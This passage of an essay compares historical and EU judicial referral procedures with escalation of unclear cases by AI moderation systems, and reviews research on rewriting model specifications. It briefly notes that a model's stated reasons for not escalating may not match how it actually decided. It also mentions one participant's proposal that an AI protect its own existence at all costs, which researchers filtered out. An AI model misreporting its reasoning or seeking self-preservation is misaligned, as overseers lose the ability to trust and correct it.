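The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The reversal rate is a poor measure of error because it covers only the decisions that users challenged, and the reviewer may be wrong too. The Arabic post's first appeal would have counted as a reversal and its second as an upheld decision, although the post hadn't changed.

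The words "solely" and "supervision" have unclear applications of their own. A moderator who studies a complaint and rejects the model's recommendation clearly satisfies the rule, and a system with no staff clearly breaks it. It is less clear whether a moderator who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour, spending a few seconds on each, is supervising the decisions.

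## How do courts refer unclear rules to another authority?

The moderators who reviewed the Arabic post had no regular way to ask Meta's policy team what its exception for slurs meant. Judges in many legal systems can ask another authority what an unclear rule means. Governments have tried such procedures for more than two centuries and have abandoned some of them.

### Judges who had to ask the lawmaker

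The leaders of the French Revolution distrusted judges. Desrayaud, in *Juge et partie*, describes the Enlightenment fear that a judgment might express only a magistrate's arbitrary will. A law of August 1790 therefore barred courts from making general rules and required them to ask the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This procedure, the *référé législatif*, relied on judges to notice and report their own doubts.

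A second law, later that year, added a form of referral that applied even if every judge felt sure what the law meant. The new national court of review, the Tribunal de cassation, could annul a judgment and send the case to a different court. If it had annulled two judgments in a case and a third court still ruled the same way, the legislature had to declare the law's meaning.

Courts could wait years for an answer. In September 1798, Jacqueminot reported to one of the legislature's two chambers on a question from the Tribunal de cassation about the meaning of several articles of a law passed in January 1794 (*Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*).

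By 1801 few people defended voluntary referral to the legislature. In *Discours préliminaire du premier projet de Code civil*, his introduction to the draft French civil code, Portalis complained that courts had been sending litigants to the legislature whenever a law was missing or seemed obscure. The Tribunal de cassation had consistently treated this as a denial of justice. Portalis thought the delay was ruinous for the parties, and that a law passed to settle a live dispute would often look partial and would apply retroactively. He argued that legislators could be misled as easily as judges, and that nobody could correct their mistakes the way a higher court could correct a judge's. He also expected daily private disputes to distract legislators from the general interest.

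Portalis was defending his own draft and doesn't count the referrals, but his view prevailed. Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804 made it an offence for a judge to refuse to decide because the law was silent, obscure or inadequate. Referral after repeated disagreement lasted longer, until laws of 1828 and 1837 replaced it. Since 1837, a court that receives a case after a second annulment on the same ground has had to follow the court of review on the point of law.

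He made an exception for criminal cases. A dispute over property needs an answer even if no law covers it, because otherwise the parties may come to blows. But if no law clearly forbids what somebody did, the court can let him go.

Prussia's code of 1794, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The General Law Code for the Prussian States*, required a judge who found a law's meaning doubtful to ask a law commission, without naming the parties. The commission's answer bound the judge, although the parties kept their usual rights of appeal. If no law covered a dispute, the judge instead decided it from general principles and similar cases, and reported the gap to the chief of justice.

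The commission issued many volumes of supplementary rules, and waiting for its answers delayed trials. A royal order of 1798 abolished judges' duty to ask it. Judges then had to resolve doubtful wording themselves and report it afterwards, as they already did with gaps. The government could still learn which provisions caused trouble, but the parties no longer had to wait for an answer.

### References to the European Court of Justice

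Courts in all 27 member states of the European Union apply EU law and could easily interpret it differently. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what a provision means. This request is called a preliminary reference. The Court of Justice interprets the provision, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case.

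Only a court can refer a question, though the parties may urge it to. Any court that needs the answer to give judgment may refer the question, and it must do so if nobody can appeal its decision. This stricter rule makes sense because no higher court can correct that court's misreading, and other courts will copy it.

Read literally, this duty would send every question of EU law that arose in a supreme court to Luxembourg. The Court of Justice limited it in *CILFIT* (1982), a dispute over whether wool was an "animal product". If it was, an EU regulation might have stopped Italy from charging importers for health inspections. Italy's health ministry argued that the answer was too obvious to need a reference. As *Cilfit still fits* summarises the judgment, a court of last instance need not refer in three situations:

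- The question is irrelevant to the outcome.
- The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision.
- The correct application is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

The last exception is a strict written test of when a rule is clear. The national judges must be convinced that the answer would be as obvious to courts in the other member states and to the Court of Justice as it is to them. They must also remember that all the language versions of an EU law (there are now 24) are equally authentic, that words may have a special meaning in EU law, and that a provision must be read in light of its context and aims.

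Few judges can compare 24 languages, and critics called the test unworkable. In April 2021 Advocate General Michal Bobek, one of the Court's independent legal advisers, urged the Court to revisit it. Debrecen Sun's *The court should revisit its case law* (2021) reports his argument that requests were rising staggeringly while judicial resources were limited, so referring every reasonable doubt was neither feasible nor warranted. He proposed that courts should have to refer only general questions of interpretation, not questions about how a rule applies to particular facts, and only when there are at least two reasonably possible readings and existing case law gives no answer.

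In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a case about a cleaning contract at Italian railway stations, the Court of Justice of the European Union kept all three exceptions to the duty to refer but made the test of obviousness easier to apply. National judges don't have to check every language version of a provision, though they must consider differences they know about. Another possible reading creates reasonable doubt only if it is plausible enough given the provision's context and purpose. Judges must also weigh the risk that courts across the EU will reach different decisions.

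Since *Consorzio*, a court of last instance that decides not to refer a question must also give reasons showing which exception applies. *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort* describes this duty as a way to limit national courts' discretion by making its use more transparent. Verfassungsblog's *In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust?* (2021) found that, at first sight, the judgment showed little trust in national courts. In *Kubera* (2024), the Court extended the duty to supreme courts that choose which appeals to hear. Before turning a case away, such a court must consider whether the case raises a question it should refer.

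### When other courts disagree

A judge deciding whether other judges would find an answer obvious may have evidence in their earlier rulings on the same point. Two judgments of 9 September 2015 concern how much weight such rulings should get.

*Ferreira da Silva* began with the closure of a Portuguese charter airline, Air Atlantis. Its main shareholder, the national airline TAP, took over some of its aircraft, routes and staff. Employees who had lost their jobs argued that this was a "transfer of a business", which would have protected them under EU law. A Lisbon labour court largely agreed with them, but an appeal court did not. Portugal's Supreme Court sided with the appeal court and refused to refer the question because it saw no real doubt.

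The Court of Justice held that the Portuguese Supreme Court should have referred the question. The Portuguese courts had disagreed about the phrase, and courts in several other countries had also struggled with it and repeatedly asked the Court of Justice about it. Disagreement among lower courts would not have been enough on its own, since a supreme court may properly think that a lower court has missed an obvious answer. The Court of Justice then ruled that the phrase did cover events like these, rejecting the reading that the Portuguese Supreme Court had found obvious.

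In *X and van Dijk*, Dutch courts had to decide whether certificates from Luxembourg's social security authority bound the Dutch tax authorities in cases about workers on Rhine barges. An appeal court had referred a question on this point to the Court of Justice. The Dutch Supreme Court thought the answer was clear, and asked whether the lower court's doubt required it to refer the question too. The Court of Justice held that it did not, because a supreme court may rely on its own careful assessment without waiting for the answer to the lower court's question. It also need not show that administrative authorities would find the answer obvious.

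Together, the judgments treat disagreement as stronger evidence that a rule is unclear when more independent readers have struggled with it. A supreme court remains free to decide when one other court has doubts, but not when there has been long-running confusion in several countries. *Consorzio* later added that a court of last instance must be especially vigilant when told of conflicting lines of decisions. None of the three judgments sets a number, so courts still have to judge the cases in between.

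### How long the answers take

In 2025 the Court of Justice kept 580 new references from national courts, the most in five years, and passed another 65 to the EU's General Court. Since 2024 the General Court has handled references in six areas, including value added tax and compensation for delayed air passengers. The case counts are from Gaudissart's table in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, which uses the Court of Justice of the European Union's own figures.

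| References to the Court of Justice | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 567 | 546 | 518 | 573 | 580 |
| Closed | 547 | 564 | 532 | 580 | 561 |
| Pending at the end of the year | 792 | 774 | 760 | 753 | 772 |
| Average duration in months | 16.7 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |

The durations exclude references that ended without a ruling and the time the national court spends on the case before and after the reference. At the 2025 pace, the 772 pending references would take about 16 and a half months to clear, and the wait will grow if questions arrive faster than the judges can answer them.

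Some urgent cases, such as those of people in custody, can take a faster route. It took 3.4 months on average in 2025, but the Court had granted only four of that year's 32 requests for it by the end of December.

### Certified questions in the United States

Federal courts in the United States often have to apply state law, for instance when a resident of one state sues a resident of another. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to follow the state's highest court on what that law is. If that court has never considered the point, a federal judge can predict what it would say, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". In nearly every state, some or all federal courts can also ask that court to answer the question, which is then called a "certified question".

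The conditions resemble those in *CILFIT*. Under a model law that many states have adopted in some form, the answer must be able to decide an issue in the case, and there must be no controlling state decision, constitutional provision or statute. But federal courts have no general duty to ask. The Supreme Court left the choice to their discretion in *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974).

The state court doesn't have to answer, either. In *Tunick v. Safir* (2000), a photographer wanted to pose a large group of nude models on a Manhattan street. New York law banned public nudity but exempted anyone performing in a "play, exhibition, show or entertainment". A federal appeals court asked New York's highest court about the scope of this law. The state court declined to answer, so the federal judges decided the appeal themselves and upheld an order allowing the shoot.

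In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer sued one of the leaders of a Louisiana protest for negligence after an unknown person there threw a hard object at him and badly injured him. A federal appeals court predicted that Louisiana law would allow the claim. The US Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have asked Louisiana's highest court first, because state law was uncertain, the question involved a choice between values, and the answer might make it unnecessary to decide a difficult point about free speech. It added that unsettled state law alone does not require a federal court to ask.

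The appeals court sent its questions in June 2021, and Louisiana's Supreme Court answered in March 2022 that the law did allow such a claim. The answer matched the original prediction, so the nine-month wait, on top of the appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, did not improve accuracy. But the answer now came from the court with authority over Louisiana law, and it can be used in later cases too. The U.S. Supreme Court presumably had those later cases in mind when it wrote in *Lehman Brothers* that certification saves time in the long run, though it offered no figures.

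### Too many questions or too few?

The share of references that the Court of Justice closes by short reasoned order is a rough sign of over-referral. The Court can issue such an order when a question is clearly inadmissible, when its earlier judgments already answer the question, or when the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. Gaudissart reports that these orders ended 55 of the 458 preliminary references closed in 2025 (12%), counting joined cases once. Another 76 ended without a ruling, for example because the national court withdrew its question.

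Easy questions also reach full judgment. Across all types of case, Advocates General gave opinions in 31% of cases in 2025, down from 39% in 2024. Gaudissart attributes the fall mainly to a lack of new points of law. But lower courts may ask whenever they need an answer, so an easy question from one of them doesn't mean that the test for supreme courts is too strict.

Many questions also overlap, so a count of references overstates the number of separate doubts about EU law. Italian courts sent 110 references in 2025, half of them in February. Gaudissart attributes the high total largely to a surge in migrants' challenges to removal, which raised the question of what counts as a "safe country of origin".

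Courts that avoid asking are harder to count, because the register records only the questions that courts send. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice clarifies the obligation for national supreme courts* states that national supreme courts have refused to refer for reasons outside the permitted exceptions, but gives no examples. The number of references varies greatly between countries. From 2021 to 2025, French courts sent 107 and Austrian courts sent 180, although France has more than seven times as many people. This difference may reflect how many EU law disputes arise in each country, or how readily its lower courts ask, as much as any reluctance among French judges.

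Individual judgments are better evidence. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice held for the first time that a country had broken EU law because its highest court had failed to refer a question. The Conseil d'État, France's supreme administrative court, had declined to follow an earlier judgment on a British dividend tax because it thought the French tax was different. The Court of Justice held that the Conseil d'État could not have been certain that its reasoning would be equally obvious to others. In both this case and *Ferreira da Silva*, a supreme court was confident when it should have referred the question. The two cases show that experienced judges can misapply a demanding written test, though not how often they do.

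### What AI systems can borrow

A company could give a model a version of the *CILFIT* test, under which the model decides a case only if other competent reviewers and the team that owns the policy would find the same answer equally obvious. This test doesn't rely on the model's own confidence, and the company can use it without first settling whether unclear cases have right answers.

This is difficult because the model has to predict what other readers would think, and the LLMs in Ni and colleagues' tests had limited success at that. A developer can supplement the prediction with evidence of actual disagreement, as the 2015 judgments do. One dissenting model on a panel would be a reason to look again, while repeated splits among human reviewers would require escalation. The French rule on repeated annulments is a precedent for escalating posts on which moderators reverse each other.

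Courts also have a good format for the question. A national court has to send the EU Court of Justice the facts, the relevant provisions, its reasons for doubt and why the answer matters. It may add its own proposed answer. A park assistant could likewise ask whether "vehicle" in the council's rule includes cargo bicycles, and set out the two readings and the verdict that follows from each. It would ask about cargo bicycles in general rather than one visitor's case, following Bobek, and leave out the visitor's name, following the Prussian code.

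The answer should bind the assistant in later cases, as a preliminary ruling does in practice for courts throughout the EU, whereas Meta can reject the Oversight Board's advisory opinions. Under *CILFIT*, a court need not refer a question again once the Court of Justice has answered it, and an assistant with a searchable record of rulings could likewise avoid repeating questions. It would still have to judge whether an electric cargo bicycle raises the same question as an ordinary one, and it could judge wrongly.

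The number of cases is a much bigger problem for an AI system than for a court. The Court of Justice closed 561 references in 2025, while the detector in the earlier example flagged 1,210 posts out of 10,000. Speed matters too, because a shop with a 30-day returns window could not wait 17 months to learn whether headphones are "unused". If most escalations need an answer within minutes, front-line staff will usually have to give it, and few of them can decide what the policy means.

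Two ways around this come from the older systems. A rule owner can set a default for doubtful cases, as Portalis did for crimes, so that anything the ban doesn't clearly cover may enter the park. Or the system can decide and report the doubt afterwards, as Prussian judges did from 1798. Neither is safe if a wrong decision would be hard to reverse. When the system is unsure whether to refuse benefits, it may be better to keep paying them until someone with authority answers, much as a national court can order interim measures while it waits for a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice.

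States can also face consequences when their courts fail to refer a question. Under *Köbler* (2003), people harmed by a supreme court's manifest breach of EU law can claim damages from the state, and an unjustified failure to refer can contribute to such a breach. In *Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had denied a man a fair hearing because its highest court ignored his request for a reference and gave no reasons.

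A model can easily write reasons for not escalating, but it pays no damages and has no reputation among other judges to protect. Its stated reasons also may not match how it reached its verdict. The company that runs the model can be held responsible, but it also pays for every human review, so it has a motive to prefer fewer escalations. Someone outside the team that pays for reviews would therefore need to check a sample of the cases the model kept and have the power to reopen them.

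## How can escalated cases be used to rewrite the rules?

A ruling on one pair of headphones helps the next customer only if somebody records it where the model will use it. Like the Prussian judges' reports, escalated cases can also show a company which provisions need rewriting.

In August 2023, OpenAI described an early version of this process for content moderation. Policy experts labelled a small set of examples under a draft policy, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 to explain its labels, looked for wording that might have caused the difference, clarified it and ran the comparison again. Some differences were GPT-4's mistakes, so a difference was a reason to check the wording but didn't prove it was unclear. The method also missed unclear passages when GPT-4 and the experts happened to apply them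 the same way.

A shop using escalated cases to rewrite its returns policy would start by grouping them by clause. Suppose reviewers ruled on 200 returns last month, and 80 of them depended on whether the goods were "unused". The shop can amend the text, add an example to it, or keep the wording and let reviewers continue to use their judgement. It should also sample the returns that the model decided without escalating, in case some of those were also unclear.

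Before changing the wording, the shop should set aside some of the 80 cases, along with returns that everyone found clear under the old policy. It can then check whether the new wording settles the set-aside cases, which its drafters didn't see, and whether it changes any verdicts on the clear returns that nobody wanted to change.

### Gaps and forks

The right repair depends on what is wrong with the text. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the standards for 5G mobile networks, whose components often come from different manufacturers. The standards define valid messages in a formal syntax and describe in ordinary prose what a component should do with them. For each state a component can be in and each message it can receive, the researchers ask how many next states the text allows. The text is complete if it allows exactly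 one. They call it a gap if it allows none and a fork if it allows two or more.

A gap is a situation that no rule covers. For example, the standard lets one unit ask another to release a phone's connection but doesn't specify what the second unit should do if it holds no such connection. The drafters can fix a gap by writing the missing rule. In a fork, a rule does apply but is loose enough to allow incompatible readings. The drafters can narrow it until only one reading is possible, or make the choice explicit. The earlier example of the drone in the park is a gap, and "landscaping" is a fork.

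Neither needs a repair if the situation can't arise or if every reading leads to the same result. The researchers' tool, SpecLens, takes a language model through these questions step by step. Two experts accepted 185 of its 197 findings, and 60 caused two independent implementations of the standards to behave differently. In one case, when a valid command named an out-of-date session, one implementation ended a single session and the other cut the device's entire connection.

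When the researchers gave whole specifications to frontier models without this structure, fewer than half of the faults the models reported held up on inspection. A third were freedoms that the standard grants on purpose. A company that asks a model to list the problems in its policy should therefore expect many suggestions to remove intentional discretion.

### Testing a specification before cases arrive

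Developers can also invent difficult cases instead of waiting for them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, did this to test the documents that AI companies write to govern their models' behaviour. They drew 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

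Twelve models answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far the answer favoured each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers used OpenAI's published Model Spec to test whether disagreement indicates a fault in the text. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table counts an answer as failing if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

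| Answers from the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests that split OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The bottom row matters most here. If five quite different answers all break the spec, the spec may leave no acceptable answer. When the researchers read such cases, they did find principles that contradicted each other. But the models could also all fail because they give in to a demanding user, which would be a fault in the models. The method works well for choosing what to read. A policy team that read 1,000 requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed would find about 51 where all five failed, compared with 11 in a random thousand.

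The judges often disagreed about what the spec required. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the spec's principles, so it also shows which passages need revision. The disagreement makes the failure rates uncertain, too. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

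Zhang and colleagues diagnose problems in the spec but don't test a reworded version, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement better drafting would remove.

### Having a model rewrite the rule

He and colleagues, whose panels of simulated interpreters appeared earlier, did test reworded rules. In principle, they want the set of rules *C* that minimises

maxₛ *D*(*C*, *s*) + *λ*Ω(*C*)

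*D*(*C*, *s*) is the entropy of the interpreters' verdicts in scenario *s*, so the first term is the disagreement in the worst scenario. Ω penalises undesirable rewrites, such as those that are very long, hard to read or far from the original, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. The experiments instead minimise average disagreement over a set of scenarios.

They used the panel in which one Qwen model judges each scenario under twelve interpretive strategies, and chose the five rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution that divided the panel most. In the simpler method, a smaller Qwen model, the refiner, sees three conversations that split the panel and writes ten new versions of the rule. The panel judges a set of difficult conversations under each version, and the version with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The process ends after ten rounds, or sooner if a round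 lowers entropy by less than 0.01.

The second method trains the refiner by reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted average of a score for agreement among the interpreters and a score for similarity to the original text. For each rule, the researchers then took the versions that most of their seven human reviewers thought had kept its meaning, and picked the one with the lowest entropy. The table gives average entropy, in bits, on 5,000 conversations that neither method had used.

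| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | Not "promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" privacy, property and similar rights | Not "infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
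| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites make the duty much easier to satisfy, while the last two may make it too hard. A strict reader would have to fail a cake recipe, for example, because it doesn't prioritise actions that reduce global risks. Entropy is zero whether all twelve interpreters pass the recipe or all twelve fail it, and the figures don't show which happened. Anyone who uses this method should therefore also count how many verdicts changed, and in which direction.

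The penalty for straying from the original rule gives limited protection because it counts changed characters, and adding "not" changes very few characters but reverses the rule's meaning. The human reviewers saw fewer shifts in meaning with the trained refiner than with the simpler method, but He and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantees a rule that matches its makers' intent. Their paper appeared in a 2026 special feature on law and AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The feature's introduction, *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to refine rules without settling for mere consistency.

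### Fixing how everyone reads the rule

Instead of rewriting a rule, developers can tell every model how to interpret it, much as courts follow canons of interpretation. In a panel of five models tested by He and colleagues, the models usually disagreed less when they all followed the same interpretive strategy, but how much this helped depended on the rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it over the rule about desiring "solely" humanity's benefit.

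A reading instruction can apply to a whole constitution at once, while the rewriting methods worked on each rule separately and so couldn't resolve conflicts between rules. A rule owner can also withdraw one instruction more easily than a hundred amendments. But an instruction can't fill a gap in the rules. If the park's keepers are instructed to read "vehicle" narrowly, they still don't know what the council would want done about drones.

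The experiments don't show which approach works better, because they used different panels and different rules. For each panel, the researchers picked the five rules that divided it most, and the two sets have no rule in common. Which rules look most in need of repair therefore depends on the panel.

### Keeping rulings as precedents

If a model can look up past rulings, they can guide later cases without any change to the rule. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng and colleagues proposed building a collection of cases for AI systems. They start with questions people might ask a model in a given field, ask experts which features of a case matter, have a language model vary those features to produce new cases, and invite the public to judge the results.

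The variations are useful because a single ruling doesn't show which similar cases it covers. If the shop accepts headphones that somebody tested for two hours, it could ask the same reviewers whether they would accept headphones tested for ten minutes, two days or two weeks, or for two hours but returned in a torn box. A few answers would show much of what the shop means by "unused" without anyone having to define it.

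Precedents can conflict, and a change of policy can make old ones wrong without removing them from the collection. A front-line reviewer's decision on one return may also reflect only her opinion at the time, so someone responsible for the rule should approve a ruling before the model treats it as a precedent.

### Clear to whom?

He and colleagues tested their rewritten rules on new conversations, but with the same model and twelve strategies that had guided the rewriting. The low entropy shows that the new wording is clear when that model applies those strategies.

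The same principles can lead to different choices depending on how they are applied. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examined constitutions that a model had written by inferring principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Each constitution was applied in two ways. In one, a model read all the principles and picked a response. In the other, a model judged separately which response each principle favoured, and the response with the most principles in its favour won. The two methods picked the same response 73% of the time, while a coin toss would have matched either method 50% of the time. The constitutions didn't specify what to do when principles conflicted, so each method resolved conflicts differently.

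Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured in 73% of cases, compared with about 81% within a single model. These machine-written lists of principles are cruder than a developer's own constitution, in which the developer may explain its priorities at length. Still, a company that replaces its model should repeat its tests, because wording refined for the old model may be unclear to the new one.

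Clifford and colleagues also rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had succeeded or failed. Agreement between the two methods rose by five percentage points, to 78%. But the model that read the whole list matched people's actual choices 65.5% of the time, only one point more than before.

### More detail, more edges

If the shop defines "unused" as "never switched on", the tested headphones are clearly ineligible, and reviewers will agree about them. But a speaker that a customer switched on and found broken also counts as used, and it is unclear whether a demonstration in the shop counts as use. The new wording settles one group of cases but creates other unclear ones. Dang and colleagues describe the same problem in 5G standards, where each release adds messages and fields faster than the prose can cover their combinations.

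Detail can still help. Among the Polymarket contracts with clauses about edge cases, the more thorough ones had lower odds of a dispute. The shop should be able to learn from the test on fresh cases whether its own clause helps, provided that some of those cases are difficult under the new definition.

### Vagueness that somebody chose

Some rule owners keep their rules vague to leave room for judgement. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the current constitution for Anthropic's Claude models explicitly prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, but states its other values broadly and argues for them, to encourage good judgement over rigid rules. A refiner that minimised disagreement would treat most of that document as defective. In Zhang and colleagues' test, models sometimes gave very different answers that all complied with OpenAI's spec. The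 researchers take this as a sign that the spec can't be used to distinguish better answers from worse ones, but a rule owner might be content with any of them.

The rule's owner therefore has to say which passages are vague on purpose. Escalated cases can still show whether reviewers use their discretion sensibly on those passages, and keeping a few rulings as examples may help more than writing a definition.

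Revising a rule also involves choosing whose reading to keep. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. *Governing AI through character* points out that researchers then moderated, grouped and merged the statements and set the threshold for including them, so they kept control of the result. Some filtering was necessary, since one participant proposed that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. But merging also hides disagreement. If the shop's reviewers had split 50 to 30 over the 80 returns, a new definition of "unused" would follow the 50 and leave no record of the other 30. Keeping the minority's reasons beside the new text would help whoever has to revise it next.

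## Is it easier to recognise an unclear case than to resolve it?

A park keeper can tell that a vehicle ban is unclear about skateboards without knowing how the council would rule on them. Escalation relies on unclear cases being easier to recognise than to resolve. If both took equal skill, the models that most need to escalate cases would also be the worst at choosing which ones.

Recognising an unclear case here means predicting that competent readers of the rule would disagree about it, with, say, at least a fifth dissenting. Resolving it means giving the verdict the rule owner would accept.

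Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing recognition with resolution. If 3% of cases are contested, a system that calls every case clear is right 97% of the time without recognising any contested cases. The AUROC works better because it measures how often a system ranks a pair of cases in the right order. To test recognition, each pair would contain a clear case and a contested one. To test resolution, it would contain a case the owner would permit and one the owner would prohibit.

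### Arguments that recognition is easier

A reader can show that a case is contested by finding one good argument for each side, without deciding which is better. To resolve the case, she also has to weigh the arguments as the rule owner would.

The arguments have to be good, however, because a capable lawyer or language model can argue either side of almost any case, even that a parked family car is a picnic shelter rather than a vehicle. Two opposing arguments show that a case is unclear only if each would persuade a fair number of competent readers, and judging that takes some of the same skill as weighing the arguments. Failing to think of a second argument also doesn't show that none exists.

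Another argument is that a calibrated resolver can already recognise contested cases, because they are the ones it gives a probability near 50%. This holds only for a model that has all the relevant facts and knowledge, so that any remaining doubt comes from the rule. Otherwise a 50% may also come from ignorance, as with the model that had never learned what a bakfiets is. A model that gives 50% to 50 clear permissions and 50 clear prohibitions because it can't tell them apart is still perfectly calibrated on them. The argument therefore shows only that recognition is no harder than nearly perfect resolution, which doesn't help a weak model.

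The best reason to expect recognition to be easier is that disagreement among readers can limit how accurately anyone can resolve a case. If readers divide 60/40, and the rule owner's ruling is no more predictable than a randomly chosen reader's answer, no resolver can expect to be right more than 60% of the time. Recognition has no such limit, since someone who knew how readers would vote could recognise every contested case. The limit on resolution depends on the rule owner as well as the rule, since a council whose views on skateboards are well known would be easier to predict.

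### Showing that nothing settles a case

These arguments concern contested cases. Calling a case indeterminate is a much stronger claim, because it means that no acceptable argument settles the case. One winning argument is enough to resolve a case, but showing that it is indeterminate requires ruling out every possible winning argument, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

Ronald Dworkin argued in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" (1996) that being uncertain about a case doesn't justify saying that it has no right answer. Someone who finds neither side convincing can say that she is uncertain, but one side may still be right. Dworkin held that calling the case indeterminate is a further claim, which needs its own argument.

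It is sometimes easy to show that a rule leaves a question open. An order to take any five men on patrol, for example, explicitly leaves the choice of men open. But general arguments for indeterminacy, such as Endicott's argument from vagueness, show at most that some borderline cases lack an answer. They don't show that the skateboard is one of those cases.

Dworkin's demand for an argument also applies to his own side of the right-answer debate. A reader who claims there is a correct answer to whether the vehicle ban covers skateboards needs an argument, just as a reader who denies it does. A reader with neither argument should stay uncertain. A detector can likewise report that a case is contested without saying whether it has a correct answer.

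### Where do the borderline cases begin?

In Capps's example, Bob's houses run from clear yellow to clear orange. A reader asked to mark the houses whose colour is doubtful might start at the seventh or the ninth, and would struggle to defend either choice. The border between the clear cases and the borderline ones is itself unclear, and so is the border of that unclear region. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

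This makes recognition harder in one respect, because resolving the cases takes one line, while marking off the doubtful ones takes two.

Defining a contested case as one on which at least a fifth of readers dissent removes part of the problem. The threshold is arbitrary, but a survey can measure dissent, and everyone can apply the threshold in the same way. The definition still depends on who counts as a competent and informed reader, which also has borderline cases. Mistakes near the threshold usually matter little. A platform loses almost nothing if it escalates a case on which 19% of readers dissent and doesn't escalate one on which 21% do.

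Judges differ in how sure they must be of a statute's meaning before they call it clear. In 2016 Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* that he had to be about 65% sure. He thought that some of his colleagues required 90% and others only 55%. Suppose three judges with these thresholds are each 70% sure of the same reading. They agree on what the statute means, but two call it clear and the third calls it ambiguous, so recognising the unclear case is harder for them than resolving it.

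The line may also move with the stakes. In *High-Stakes Interpretation*, Doerfler observes that courts become less willing to call a text unambiguous when a lot depends on it. This caution makes sense for the same reason that Chow's rule sets a higher threshold when errors are worse. But the number of readers who would disagree about the text doesn't change with the stakes, so a developer should measure disagreement first and choose the threshold for escalation separately.

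### Courts that split over whether a clause is clear

American courts read ambiguous insurance clauses in the customer's favour, so they have a practical reason to decide whether a clause is ambiguous. Many policies exclude damage caused by "pollution". *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes courts that disagreed about whether this exclusion covers fumes inside a building. One court held that it applied "clearly and unambiguously" to fumes from a sealant. Another found the clause ambiguous in a case where solvent fumes had drifted a short distance and injured someone, so the insurer lost.

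Courts also disagree about whether conflicting rulings on a clause are evidence that it is ambiguous. An Ohio court held in 1934 that a clause's ambiguity "ceases to be an open" question once courts in many places have reached conflicting conclusions about it. In *Park-Ohio Industries v. Home Indemnity* (1992), a federal appeals court applying Ohio law refused to treat conflicting decisions elsewhere as proof, because it found the language plain and therefore had to apply it. The EU's test of clarity is closer to the older Ohio view.

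Bryan Garner, who edits *Black's Law Dictionary*, takes the middle position that disagreement alone doesn't make a text ambiguous, but persistent disagreement is evidence that it is. This seems right for courts, where each party has a motive to claim that the wording supports its side. Disagreement among judges with no stake in the result is better evidence, although judges can still make mistakes.

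### How well people predict disagreement

Solan and colleagues tested whether people can tell when others would read a clause differently. Psychologists had already found that people overestimate how many others share their views, a tendency called false consensus bias. The study used two scenarios with facts similar to those courts had disagreed about. In one, workers at a sand company developed a lung disease from breathing in sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused it. In the other, a blast at a ski resort damaged a nearby house, and the question was whether this was "earth movement".

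The researchers questioned 120 people in a park and 64 judges at a conference. Each person read one scenario, answered yes, no or "can't decide", and estimated how many out of 100 people like them would give the same answer. The table compares these estimates with the actual shares.

| Scenario and answer | Laypeople: actual | Laypeople: expected | Judges: actual | Judges: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
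| Pollution: yes | 45% | 61% | 12% | 70% |
| Pollution: no | 42% | 63% | 61% | 69% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Earth movement: yes | 40% | 67% | 23% | 71% |
| Earth movement: no | 40% | 63% | 71% | 73% |
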